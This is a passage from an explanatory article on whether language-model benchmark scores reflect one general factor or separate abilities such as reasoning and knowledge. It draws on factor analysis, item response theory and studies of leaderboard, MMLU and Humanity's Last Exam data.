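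AI researchers could easily collect thousands of indicators by treating each benchmark item as one. But adding indicators only gives a more precise estimate of whatever they have in common, which for the leaked benchmarks is exposure to the answers.

### A pattern without a name

Peeters warns against the nominal fallacy, the belief that naming a factor explains it or shows that it exists. Suppose a statistician receives the original six correlations, from 0.42 to 0.72, in a table with no labels. They could recover all four loadings and confirm that the three products match, but they couldn't tell whether the numbers came from mathematics benchmarks, school examinations or four leaked tests. To call η "mathematical ability", someone would have to know what the questions required and whether the language models had already seen them.

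## Why benchmark scores rise together: the general factor

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. Spearman found the same pattern in pupils' marks in 1904. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. The simplest explanation is a general factor, a single latent variable on which all or nearly all of the tests load.

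*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first principal component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores. Psychologists have found this pattern with many sets of tests and in many populations, but they disagree about whether a single mental capacity produces it. Krakauer calls the pattern psychometric *g* and the supposed capacity psychological *g*. Someone can accept psychometric *g* and reject psychological *g*, both for people and for language models.

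### The bifactor model

If a general factor were the only link between items, two mathematics items would have no more in common than a mathematics item and a history item with the same loadings. The bifactor model adds a second link, between items in the same benchmark:

yᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + μⱼsᵢₖ + εᵢⱼ

Here y is language model i's result on item j, which belongs to benchmark k. The general factor g affects every item. The specific factor sₖ affects only the items in benchmark k. λ and μ are the item's loadings on g and sₖ. The factor model assumes that g and the specific factors are uncorrelated with one another.

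Suppose every item loads 0.7 on g and 0.4 on its benchmark's own factor. Then g accounts for 0.49 of the variance in each item, the benchmark's factor for 0.16 and error for 0.35. Two items from different benchmarks correlate at 0.49, and two from the same benchmark at 0.65. The extra 0.16 could come from a real skill, such as algebra, or from an answer format that the items share.

A specific factor, s, is what remains of a benchmark after removing g. A language model that is excellent at mathematics, but no better than its g would predict, has a mathematics factor of zero. Two models can therefore have the same score on a benchmark but differ in g. A model with g = 1 and s = 0 has an expected result of 0.7 on each item, and so does one with g = 0.43 and s = 1, but the first should do better on every other benchmark.

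### The first estimates

Kearns describes three early studies. In one, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors behind the scores of 29 language models on 34 tasks, and named them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension was the largest factor, accounting for 33 per cent of the variance the tasks shared, and it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The factor model fit the data poorly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as the researchers had expected with such a small sample.

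Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 language models and removed redundant ones until they had 591. They tried to sort the tests into abilities that psychologists recognise in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no factor model of that kind fitted acceptably. They settled on a general factor and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in scores. Krakauer notes that they preferred to say it represents achievement rather than intelligence.

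Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. The first component captured about 80 per cent of the variance in 77 language models' scores on seven benchmarks.

The figures of 33, 65.6 and 80 per cent are not directly comparable and should not be read as a rising trend. The first is a share of common variance only, while the other two are shares of all the variance, and a component also includes some of each benchmark's own error. In all three studies, one dimension stood out as the largest. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 for Burnell and colleagues and 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac.

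### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues tested the general factor against alternatives. They used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company Hugging Face ran the same six benchmarks on openly available language models. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, following instructions, a mixture of hard reasoning tasks, and "soft" reasoning about stories. The data include nearly 88 million individual answers from more than 4,000 models.

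Fitting a factor model to some 20,000 items at once isn't practical, so the researchers drew a small random sample of items from each benchmark, fitted six structures to the sample, and repeated this 400 times. They also refitted the structures after shuffling the items, so that a "mathematics" group might contain items from all six benchmarks. The table gives the results, and its last column shows how well each structure predicted held-back answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

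| Structure | CFI | CFI with items shuffled | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that depend on a general factor | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

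The first two rows give the best support for a general factor. Replacing six unrelated abilities with a single shared one raises the CFI from 0.34 to 0.76, even though the single-ability model is much simpler. The prediction column gives no such support, because six unrelated abilities predict individual answers as well as the bifactor model does. A language model's results on other mathematics items are enough to predict whether it will get a given mathematics item right, but a general factor is needed to explain why the benchmarks correlate with one another.

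Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model because it fits relatively well and predicts well, but its fit isn't good by the usual standards. Its RMSEA of 0.05 is acceptable, but its CFI of 0.84 and SRMR of 0.11 are not.

The bifactor model improves on the single general factor by 0.08, and nearly half of that improvement remains when the items are shuffled into random groups. So part of the improvement comes from having six extra factors that can absorb leftover correlations, and only part from the benchmarks measuring different things. The general factor doesn't depend on how the items are grouped.

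All six structures left some of the dependence between items unexplained. In human data, the bifactor model tends to exaggerate the general factor by absorbing such dependence. Nobody has established whether it also does so with language models.

The researchers then related the factors to model size. A tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 1.05 units in g. They gave this slope a reliability of 0.97, using the formula

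reliability = slope² ÷ (slope² + variance of the slope)

The variance here measures how much the slope changed between sets of items. A reliability of 0.97 implies a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the slope was usually between about 0.9 and 1.2. This reliability means that the link with size appears whichever items the researchers draw, not that size explains 97 per cent of g.

Size had much less to do with most of the specific factors. The slope was 0.52 for the general-knowledge benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five. Training was more strongly related to some of them. Language models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format were 1.82 units higher on the instruction-following factor, but 0.22 lower on g and 1.03 lower on the soft-reasoning factor. Different people built these language models, so the comparisons don't prove that the tuning caused the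 differences.

Finally, Hardy and colleagues ranked the language models by g, adjusting for size, type of training and who had submitted them. Only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent, but about 90 per cent of the 43 stayed in the top 10 per cent, and the two rankings correlated at 0.86 overall. The adjustment for size may also have pulled small models with unusually high scores towards what is normal for their size. The result is still a good reason not to read much into the difference between first and twentieth place.

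### Adding size as a cause

Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a language model's size, meaning its number of parameters. A factor model without data on size will fit whatever explains the most variance, and size is an obvious candidate.

To test this, Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 language models from the same leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The subtasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between scores on different subtasks was 0.64. Model size alone explained from 12 per cent of the variance in scores (on a puzzle about who is lying) to 52 per cent (on a task about humorous misspellings of names). After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

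The main comparison involved four factor models, each with five factors. Two had no information about size, while in the other two size affected every factor. One of each pair used the raw scores and the other used transformed scores:

transformed score = log[(score − c) ÷ (1 − score)]

Here c is the score from random guessing, and the full formula also shifts and rescales the result for each subtask. The transformation stretches differences near the bottom and top of the scale. On a subtask with c = 0.2, going from 0.25 to 0.30 adds 0.76, while going from 0.60 to 0.65 adds only 0.25. Stretching the low scores makes sense if a language model that barely beats guessing has to improve a lot to gain five points.

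| Scores | Size included? | Share of common variance in the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns compares the first row with the third and concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion that disappeared once the model included size. But it had already disappeared in the second row, where the model doesn't include size, so the transformation may explain the whole change. Two large factors don't rule out a general one either, since the factors can correlate and each one's share depends on how the software rotates them.

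Adding size to the factor model improved two measures that weigh fit against the number of unknowns, but it slightly lowered the CFI for the transformed scores, from 0.984 to 0.978.

In a second experiment, Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the highest fifth of scores on the missing subtask. Kearns's method had a lower error than Ruan and colleagues' principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for theirs. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it came from one subtask, which involved working out when someone could have been somewhere. Even a significant difference would have been weak evidence about the role of model size, because the two methods also differ in how they treat error and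 in whether they transform the scores before extracting abilities.

The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is more useful because it shows that size explains part of the general factor on this leaderboard but leaves much of it unexplained. If size were the only shared influence on the subtask scores, removing it would leave correlations near zero. Some of the remainder could still be scale in a broader sense, since parameter counts don't measure how much text a language model was trained on or how good that text was.

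### Which models count as the population

A correlation between benchmark scores describes the group of models it was calculated from. The Open LLM Leaderboard is an unusual group because many of its entries are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few original language models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, because these versions look like new evidence but mostly repeat the old evidence.

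Suppose the correlation between two benchmarks is 0.6. With 4,000 independent language models, its standard error would be about 0.01. If the 4,000 were exact copies of 50 originals, with 80 copies of each, the standard error would be about 0.09. If some originals were copied more often than others, they would also count for more. Ilić and Gignac removed most of the redundant models for this reason, and Hardy and colleagues included the contributor in their calculations.

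The range of dates matters at least as much. Imagine an old and a new generation of language models in equal numbers, and two skills that are completely unrelated within each generation. If developers have improved both skills by three standard deviations, the skills will correlate at 0.69 when a researcher puts the generations together:

(3² ÷ 4) ÷ (1 + 3² ÷ 4) = 2.25 ÷ 3.25 ≈ 0.69

A general factor would then show only that newer models are better at both. Krakauer makes this point by calling the models an "engineered trajectory", because developers design each one to improve on the last. In Krakauer's data, the first component captured 90 per cent of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 language models, and the models' scores on it rose with release date.

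Looking at one period at a time should remove much of this effect. When Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance was 79 per cent in 2019–2023, then 92, 80 and finally 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. However, the four periods contain only 3, 8, 7 and 4 language models. With three models, the first component must capture at least half of the variance whatever the scores are, and with four, at least a third. The last figure might mean that language models are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

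Kearns points out that companies may release only the language models that did well in internal tests. No choice of dates can solve this problem, because nobody outside the companies can sample from the models they kept back.

### Frontier models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Its creators said its benchmarks no longer captured what language models could do, especially in reasoning and in working as agents. The leaderboard had also never included closed commercial systems. Much of the evidence about the leading models comes instead from Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results.

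Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and correlations across subjects are nearly as high as those within a subject. It warns that release dates affect these figures. One of its benchmarks has results for language models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any other test would rank models released so many years apart in the same order.

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this agreement into a single number for each language model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method, which places benchmarks and language models on one scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

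expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a language model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, one at 160 should score 73 per cent and one at 170 should score 88 per cent. Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared, as long as other models link their tests. If every model that took both tests scored lower on the second, 60 per cent on the second indicates more capability than 60 per cent on the first.

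Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results for each language model. In 2026 it switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that autumn (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

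The index assumes a general factor, so it would give every language model a number even if no such factor existed. The evidence for the factor is that this number reproduces the scores used to compute it very well across 39 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A principal component analysis of the same data, limited to more recent benchmarks, gave more mixed evidence. The first component captured about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. Epoch AI had to fill many gaps in the data by copying scores from language models with similar results, which may have made the scores look more alike than they were.

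The second component was only borderline significant, but it was easy to interpret as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models. It gave high weights to benchmarks on which a language model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to vision tests and very hard mathematics. The five language models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

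Later results fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general index would predict. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these figures for two newer systems:

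| System | General index | Software index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also reached 170 in mathematics, a record at the time. A mathematics index of 170 means that a language model does as well in mathematics as expected of a system with a general index of 170. These departures of two to four points are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but they are enough to change which system leads. A bifactor model suits such data because it has a large general factor and smaller specific factors, which matter most when two systems are close.

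### Six explanations and how to separate them

None of this settles what the general factor is. At least six explanations could produce one, and several could be true together.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| One real ability | Improving it raises every benchmark in proportion to its loading | Gains on unfamiliar tasks that no developer trained for |
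| Model size | Scores are unrelated among language models of the same size | Correlations within a narrow range of sizes |
| Shared training data | Gains stop where the data stop | Training runs that leave out whole subjects |
| Many overlapping small skills | Teaching one skill raises only the benchmarks that use it | Different lessons raising different combinations of benchmarks |
| Skills that strengthen each other | Correlations grow during training | Repeated tests of many language models as they train |
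| Near-copies | The factor weakens or becomes uncertain without the copies | The same analysis with one language model per family |

Near-copies of models are the easiest to rule out as a complete explanation. Ilić and Gignac still found an average correlation of 0.73 after cutting their sample to 591 models, and Epoch AI finds a large first component among separately released commercial systems. Near-copies do make the estimates look more precise than they are.

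Size alone doesn't explain all the correlations between scores either, since some remained after Kearns removed its effect. An effect of size is also compatible with a real general ability. Larger language models might score higher because size gives them more of that ability, just as exercise improves a runner's times by improving fitness. Alternatively, size might improve performance in law, chemistry and chess separately, through different mechanisms. Correlations with size would look the same in both cases.

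#### Overlapping skills

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose that there are 1,000 small skills, all unrelated to one another, and that each test adds up a random selection of them. Two tests will correlate simply because some skills are in both selections:

correlation = number of shared skills ÷ √(skills in test 1 × skills in test 2)

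Suppose the four invented mathematics benchmarks use 810, 640, 490 and 360 of the skills. By chance, A and D should share about 292, which gives a correlation of 292 ÷ √(810 × 360) = 0.54, the same as loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 produced earlier. The other five correlations also match, so the one-factor model fits perfectly. On this interpretation, A's high loading means only that it draws on more skills than the others.

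Narrow training would distinguish Thomson's explanation from a single ability, but broad training wouldn't. If a language model picks up new skills at random, all four scores rise in the proportions 9 to 8 to 7 to 6, as they would with a single ability. If Thomson is right, teaching the model one skill might raise only A and C, and teaching it another might raise only B and D. With a single ability, training could only raise all four scores or change the score on one benchmark. Researchers would need to teach many different skills to many copies of one language model, because a single odd result could come from an error that two benchmarks share.

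#### Skills that strengthen each other

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another possibility in 2006, known as mutualism. Skills begin unrelated but help each other to develop, as reading helps a child to learn history and history gives the child more reason to read. A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Let a and b be a language model's unrelated starting aptitudes for two skills, x and y, and suppose that each skill gains half a point for every point of the other:

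x = a + 0.5y  y = b + 0.5x

Once the skills have settled, x is proportional to a + 0.5b and y is proportional to b + 0.5a. The correlation between x and y is then (2 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5²), or 0.8, although a and b are uncorrelated.

Under mutualism, the general factor results from learning, so it should be weak early in training and stronger later. AI researchers can check this by saving a language model at many points during training and testing each version. They would need many separate training runs, because the correlations between benchmark scores are calculated across models. Hardy and colleagues and Kearns compared language models at a single stage, so their results don't show whether the correlations grew during training.

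A rise in correlations wouldn't be conclusive evidence of mutualism. If random errors are a large part of early scores, correlations will grow as the errors shrink, with or without mutualism. Better evidence would be that practice in one skill makes a language model learn a second, seemingly unrelated skill faster.

#### One ability or many paid for separately

Developers train their language models on overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer notes that shared data could make scores rise together without any shared mechanism. A model trained on more text has usually been trained on more law, chemistry and chess. Money could have a similar effect, because rich companies can afford specialist data for every subject and poorer ones can't.

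Epoch AI describes two hypothetical worlds in which benchmark scores would look almost the same. In the "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and developers can improve models only by raising it. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and agents and its systems didn't turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak and thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is a better clue. That spending isn't decisive either, because specialised training might still improve other skills.

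The two worlds should differ in how systems perform on an unusual task that no developer has prepared for. In the deep world, systems with a high general index should do well on it. Epoch AI suggests looking for such a benchmark, but people outside the companies can't be sure which tasks are unusual because they don't know what was in the training data. Benchmarks on which the best systems do badly also attract more attention, which could make the general factor look weaker than it is.

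Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh came fairly close to running this test in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). They first confirmed a general factor in the scores of 156 language models on 10 standard benchmarks. They then gave 10 leading models three tasks adapted from clinical psychology: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Scores on these tasks correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world.

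But scores also depended heavily on how the researchers presented a task. On one version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only images and 0.989 when it also had a text description that added no information. A language model's general standing wouldn't predict that difference. The tasks are also old and well known, so the training data probably includes descriptions of them. Ten systems are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

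Developers could run a cleaner version of this test because they know what data their systems were trained on. They could train a series of language models of increasing general ability with one whole subject removed from the data, then train each model on a short introduction to that subject. The more able models should learn it faster in the deep world, while in the contingent world all the models should start at about the same level.

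## Testing whether reasoning is a separate ability

A large general factor leaves room for narrower abilities, and many benchmarks are meant to measure one of them, reasoning. Benchmarks usually score only the final answer, so "reasoning" here means solving multi-step problems correctly. To show that reasoning is separate from an ability such as factual knowledge, researchers need evidence that different reasoning tests agree with each other (convergent evidence) and agree less with knowledge tests (discriminant evidence). Kearns treats these two kinds of evidence as the core of construct validity. Even if a language model clearly solves mathematical problems, that alone doesn't show that "mathematical reasoning" is a separate ability.

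### Two abilities and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A multiple-choice reasoning test measures both reasoning and whatever helps with multiple-choice questions, such as ruling out unlikely options. To separate the trait from the method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare the correlations among all the scores.

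Suppose a group of language models takes four tests: a reasoning test and a knowledge test in each of two formats. The table shows three invented sets of results.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Separate abilities | Method effect | One ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (choice), reasoning (free answer) | Ability | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Knowledge (choice), knowledge (free answer) | Ability | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
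| Reasoning (choice), knowledge (choice) | Method | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning (free answer), knowledge (free answer) | Method | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning (choice), knowledge (free answer) | Neither | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning (free answer), knowledge (choice) | Neither | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Under "separate abilities", the two reasoning tests correlate more strongly with each other than with any knowledge test, even one in the same format. Under "method effect", tests correlate most strongly with others in the same format, and nothing suggests that reasoning is separate from the test format. Under "one ability", every pair of tests correlates as strongly as the two reasoning tests do in the first case. A researcher who had only the multiple-choice tests would see a single correlation of 0.70 in either of the last two cases and couldn't tell whether it came from a shared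 format or a shared ability.

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. Correlations between tests of the same trait must be clearly above zero. They must exceed the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method, and those between tests that share only a method. Finally, the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. Checking this requires at least three traits.

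Real tests often fail, and one way they can fail is by correlating too highly with a measure of something they are supposed to differ from. In one study from 1934, pupils' ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Another study compared a test of social intelligence with one of mental alertness, each with parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social intelligence parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with mental alertness parts of a different kind, such as memory with vocabulary. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the results did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

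### Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this approach to 53 language models. They kept 48 of 56 benchmarks, dropping those that barely separated the models or depended too much on answer formatting. They labelled each benchmark by what its developers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. Model rankings on a reasoning benchmark often agreed as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks, which resembles the pattern in the "one ability" column.

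They then predicted held-back individual answers for each pair of benchmarks, first from one shared ability and then from two separate ones. The table gives the average improvement from using two abilities, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
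| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, adding a second ability should help more for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark than for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. It helped less. The last row shows that the method can detect a difference, but this case is easy because refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones are inversely related as scored.

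Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format (coefficient 0.275) predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks' scores more strongly than a shared concept (0.138) did. The benchmarks didn't cover every concept in every format, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.

The method gave clearer results for particular benchmarks. BBQ is a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered, and a language model might get this wrong because of bias or poor reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

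Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a range that wide could hide a modest distinction between reasoning and knowledge. General ability is also a problem for Freiesleben's requirement that reasoning scores be uncorrelated with theoretically distinct abilities such as social intelligence, because hardly any ability could pass while the general factor is so large. Campbell and Fiske's requirement that the correlations be *lower* is more realistic.

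### Item response theory

A benchmark average discards the record of which questions a language model got right. Item response theory uses that record by giving each question its own S-shaped curve, of the kind that the Epoch Capabilities Index fits to whole benchmarks. The two-parameter version is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

*P* is the probability of a right answer, and *θ* (theta) is the language model's ability. As in that index, *b* is the difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and *a* is the slope, here called the discrimination.

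Take a question with a = 1.5 and b = 1. For a language model with θ = 0, the exponent is 1.5, and P is 1 ÷ (1 + 4.48), or about 18 per cent. On a multiple-choice test even a very weak model will sometimes guess correctly, so a three-parameter version adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

| Ability | a = 1.5, b = 1 | a = 0.5, b = 1 | a = 1.5, b = 1, floor of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
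| 0 | 18% | 38% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 82% | 62% | 86% |

The question with a = 0.5 is just as difficult but gives much less information about ability, since a weak language model does nearly as well on it as a strong one. If one language model gets only the first question right and another gets only the second, their averages are equal, but under the theory the one that answered the question with the higher a gets the higher estimate of θ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter, notes that the number of right answers is a sufficient summary only in the simpler Rasch model, where every question has the same discrimination.

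The curves also show where a test is precise. Each question contributes a²P(1 − P) of information about θ, and the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred questions like the first would give a standard error of 0.13 for a language model at θ = 1. At θ = 3 the error would be 0.31, because a model that strong answers nearly every question correctly.

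These benefits depend on the questions being locally independent and on each question's curve being the same for all language models. The second assumption is false if some models have seen the answer. The standard version also assumes a single ability, so a researcher who wants to know whether there are two has to fit a version with two abilities and compare the two versions.

### An audit of MMLU

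Paquin and Jain made this comparison for MMLU, using about 14 million answers from 1,000 open-weight language models to all 14,042 questions. They grouped the subjects as MMLU's designers had, with 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 10,889 in everything else. They assumed that STEM questions generally need more reasoning and the others more recall.

When each language model was assigned one ability for STEM questions and another for the rest, the two abilities correlated at 0.965, and the true correlation was almost certainly no higher than 0.99. Using two abilities instead of one also improved predictions of held-back answers. The improvement was statistically clear but tiny. Averaged over about 700,000 answers, it multiplied the probability assigned to a typical answer by about 1.0003.

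Whether a correlation of 0.965 between STEM and non-STEM ability indicates two separate abilities depends on the standard. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, base their definition of discriminant validity on the correlation between two measures after correcting for measurement error, which 0.965 estimates. *HTMT2* describes a lenient test, whether such a correlation differs significantly from 1. STEM and non-STEM ability pass it, but with this many answers even a trivial difference will be significant. The usual cut-off is stricter, and the value should be below 0.90 according to *Discriminant Validity Assessment and Heterotrait-monotrait Ratio of Correlations (HTMT)*, a guide from the statistics software company SmartPLS. The correlation of 0.965 exceeds it and means that the two abilities share 93 per cent of their variance. The 1,000 language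 models also included duplicates, and came down to 50 combinations of family and size.

Paquin and Jain then examined what makes the questions hard. They measured nine features of the wording, including the depth of the chain of logical steps, the rarity of the words, and the density of named entities such as people and places. Together these features explained 3.57 per cent of the variance in difficulty. Even a neural text encoder given the whole question and its answer options explained only about 13 per cent, so wording is a poor guide to difficulty in general.

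If the two groups of questions tested the same thing, each feature should affect difficulty equally in both. Paquin and Jain found differences for five of the nine features when they treated the questions as independent. But questions within a subject are not independent, and only the difference for named entities remained under every correction for this. Questions with more named entities tended to be harder in STEM, but the number of named entities was unrelated to difficulty elsewhere.

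Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU primarily measures the retrieval of facts rather than reasoning, but their results support a much smaller claim, that STEM and non-STEM questions are not quite interchangeable. As they acknowledge, the division is a rough stand-in for reasoning and recall, since college biology counts as STEM and formal logic does not. The depth of the logical chain, the feature that most directly represents reasoning, added about as much difficulty outside STEM (0.062 per unit) as inside it (0.060). If the non-STEM questions tested mainly recall, depth should matter less there. They suggest that named entities in non-STEM questions act as cues that help recall, but that should make those questions easier, and they weren't easier.

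The practical warning has a similar weakness. Of the top 50 language models on MMLU as a whole, 22 per cent drop out of the top 50 when ranked on the STEM subjects alone. Paquin and Jain found that an average of 22.4 per cent drop out when the models are ranked on equally large random sets of subjects, so the effect is not specific to STEM.

In one analysis, stronger language models seemed to lose more accuracy as STEM questions required deeper reasoning, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and this sensitivity. But the guessing floor can produce this pattern by itself, because weak models already score close to 25 per cent on the easier questions and their accuracy can't fall much further. Simulated data with a guessing floor and no real effect gave a correlation of −0.90. When the fitted curve included the floor, an effect remained, but it was less than two percentage points for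 each standard deviation of depth and each unit of ability.

An earlier experiment that Paquin and Jain cite supports the headline better than their audit does. The developers of MMLU-Pro found that language models scored much higher on MMLU-Pro when they wrote out their reasoning step by step, but that doing so didn't help on MMLU and sometimes lowered scores there. The experiment changed how the models reasoned and measured the effect on each test, whereas the audit compares differences that already existed.

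### What a correlation near 1 means

Two abilities can be distinct even if they correlate almost perfectly. Similarly, the lengths of people's left and right legs are almost perfectly correlated, but an injury can shorten one leg without changing the other. Reasoning and knowledge might also be separate but correlated in today's language models. This would be the case in what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world, where developers improve separate abilities together.

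A small calculation shows what this would take. Suppose each ability is the sum of a shared part with variance V and a separate part with variance 1, and the separate parts are unrelated. The correlation between the abilities is then

V ÷ (V + 1)

For the correlation to reach 0.965, V has to be about 28. That is plausible for a sample like Paquin and Jain's, which runs from 3.2 million parameters to more than 180 billion. Among language models of similar size and date, V might be only 1, and the same two abilities would then correlate at 0.5. Comparing similar models is an easy first test if the researcher corrects for the lower reliability of scores in a narrow group, but this comparison can't show whether the shared part is a general ability or a common budget.

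STEM and non-STEM ability differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation for 83.5 per cent of the language models. But Qwen2-72B, which Paquin and Jain describe as tuned for reasoning, was 0.88 standard deviations higher on STEM. A few such cases suggest that training a model for one of the abilities can make the two differ.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compared knowledge and reasoning without relying on subject labels. It used separate sets of questions for knowledge and multi-step reasoning in eight scientific settings, and fitted a two-parameter model to each set. The two abilities were broadly correlated except in retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it), where the reasoning required went far beyond what knowledge predicted. The study covered only three language models, which gave it 24 pairs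 of estimates.

### The subjects of Humanity's Last Exam

In the 2026 Stanford project *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested whether the eight subject areas of Humanity's Last Exam correspond to separate abilities. They analysed the answers of 29 language models to 428 text-only multiple-choice questions and concluded that the benchmark measures one general reasoning factor.

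Their main evidence is an omega coefficient of 0.998. They computed it from the loadings of a one-ability model, using the same formula that gave a composite reliability of 0.74 for the three leaked benchmarks. The formula has no term for subject-specific abilities, so it can't show that there are none. Omega also rises with the number of questions. If all 428 questions had loadings of 0.3, so that the factor explained only 9 per cent of the variance in each, omega would still be 0.98.

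Another result is harder to dismiss. After subtracting what the general factor predicted, Sharma and colleagues found that questions from the same subject were no more alike than questions from different subjects. The leftover correlations averaged −0.462 for same-subject pairs and −0.466 for different-subject pairs, though both should be near zero if the model fits. The team attributes the negative values to the type of correlation it used, which would affect both kinds of pair equally.

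They also found that ability in each of the four largest subjects correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. But the overall estimate includes each subject's own questions, which raises these correlations.

The data may have been too noisy to reveal separate abilities. Average accuracy was 17 per cent, about what random guessing among six options would give, and the fitted curves did not allow for lucky guesses. Twenty-nine language models were too few for a confirmatory factor analysis, and the eight models that Sharma and colleagues excluded for missing answers were disproportionately reasoning models. Even a perfect version of the study would not show whether reasoning is a separate ability, because it compares subjects, such as chemistry and history, rather than abilities. If the subjects share one factor, it could be reasoning, knowledge or test-taking skill.

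### Scales designed in advance

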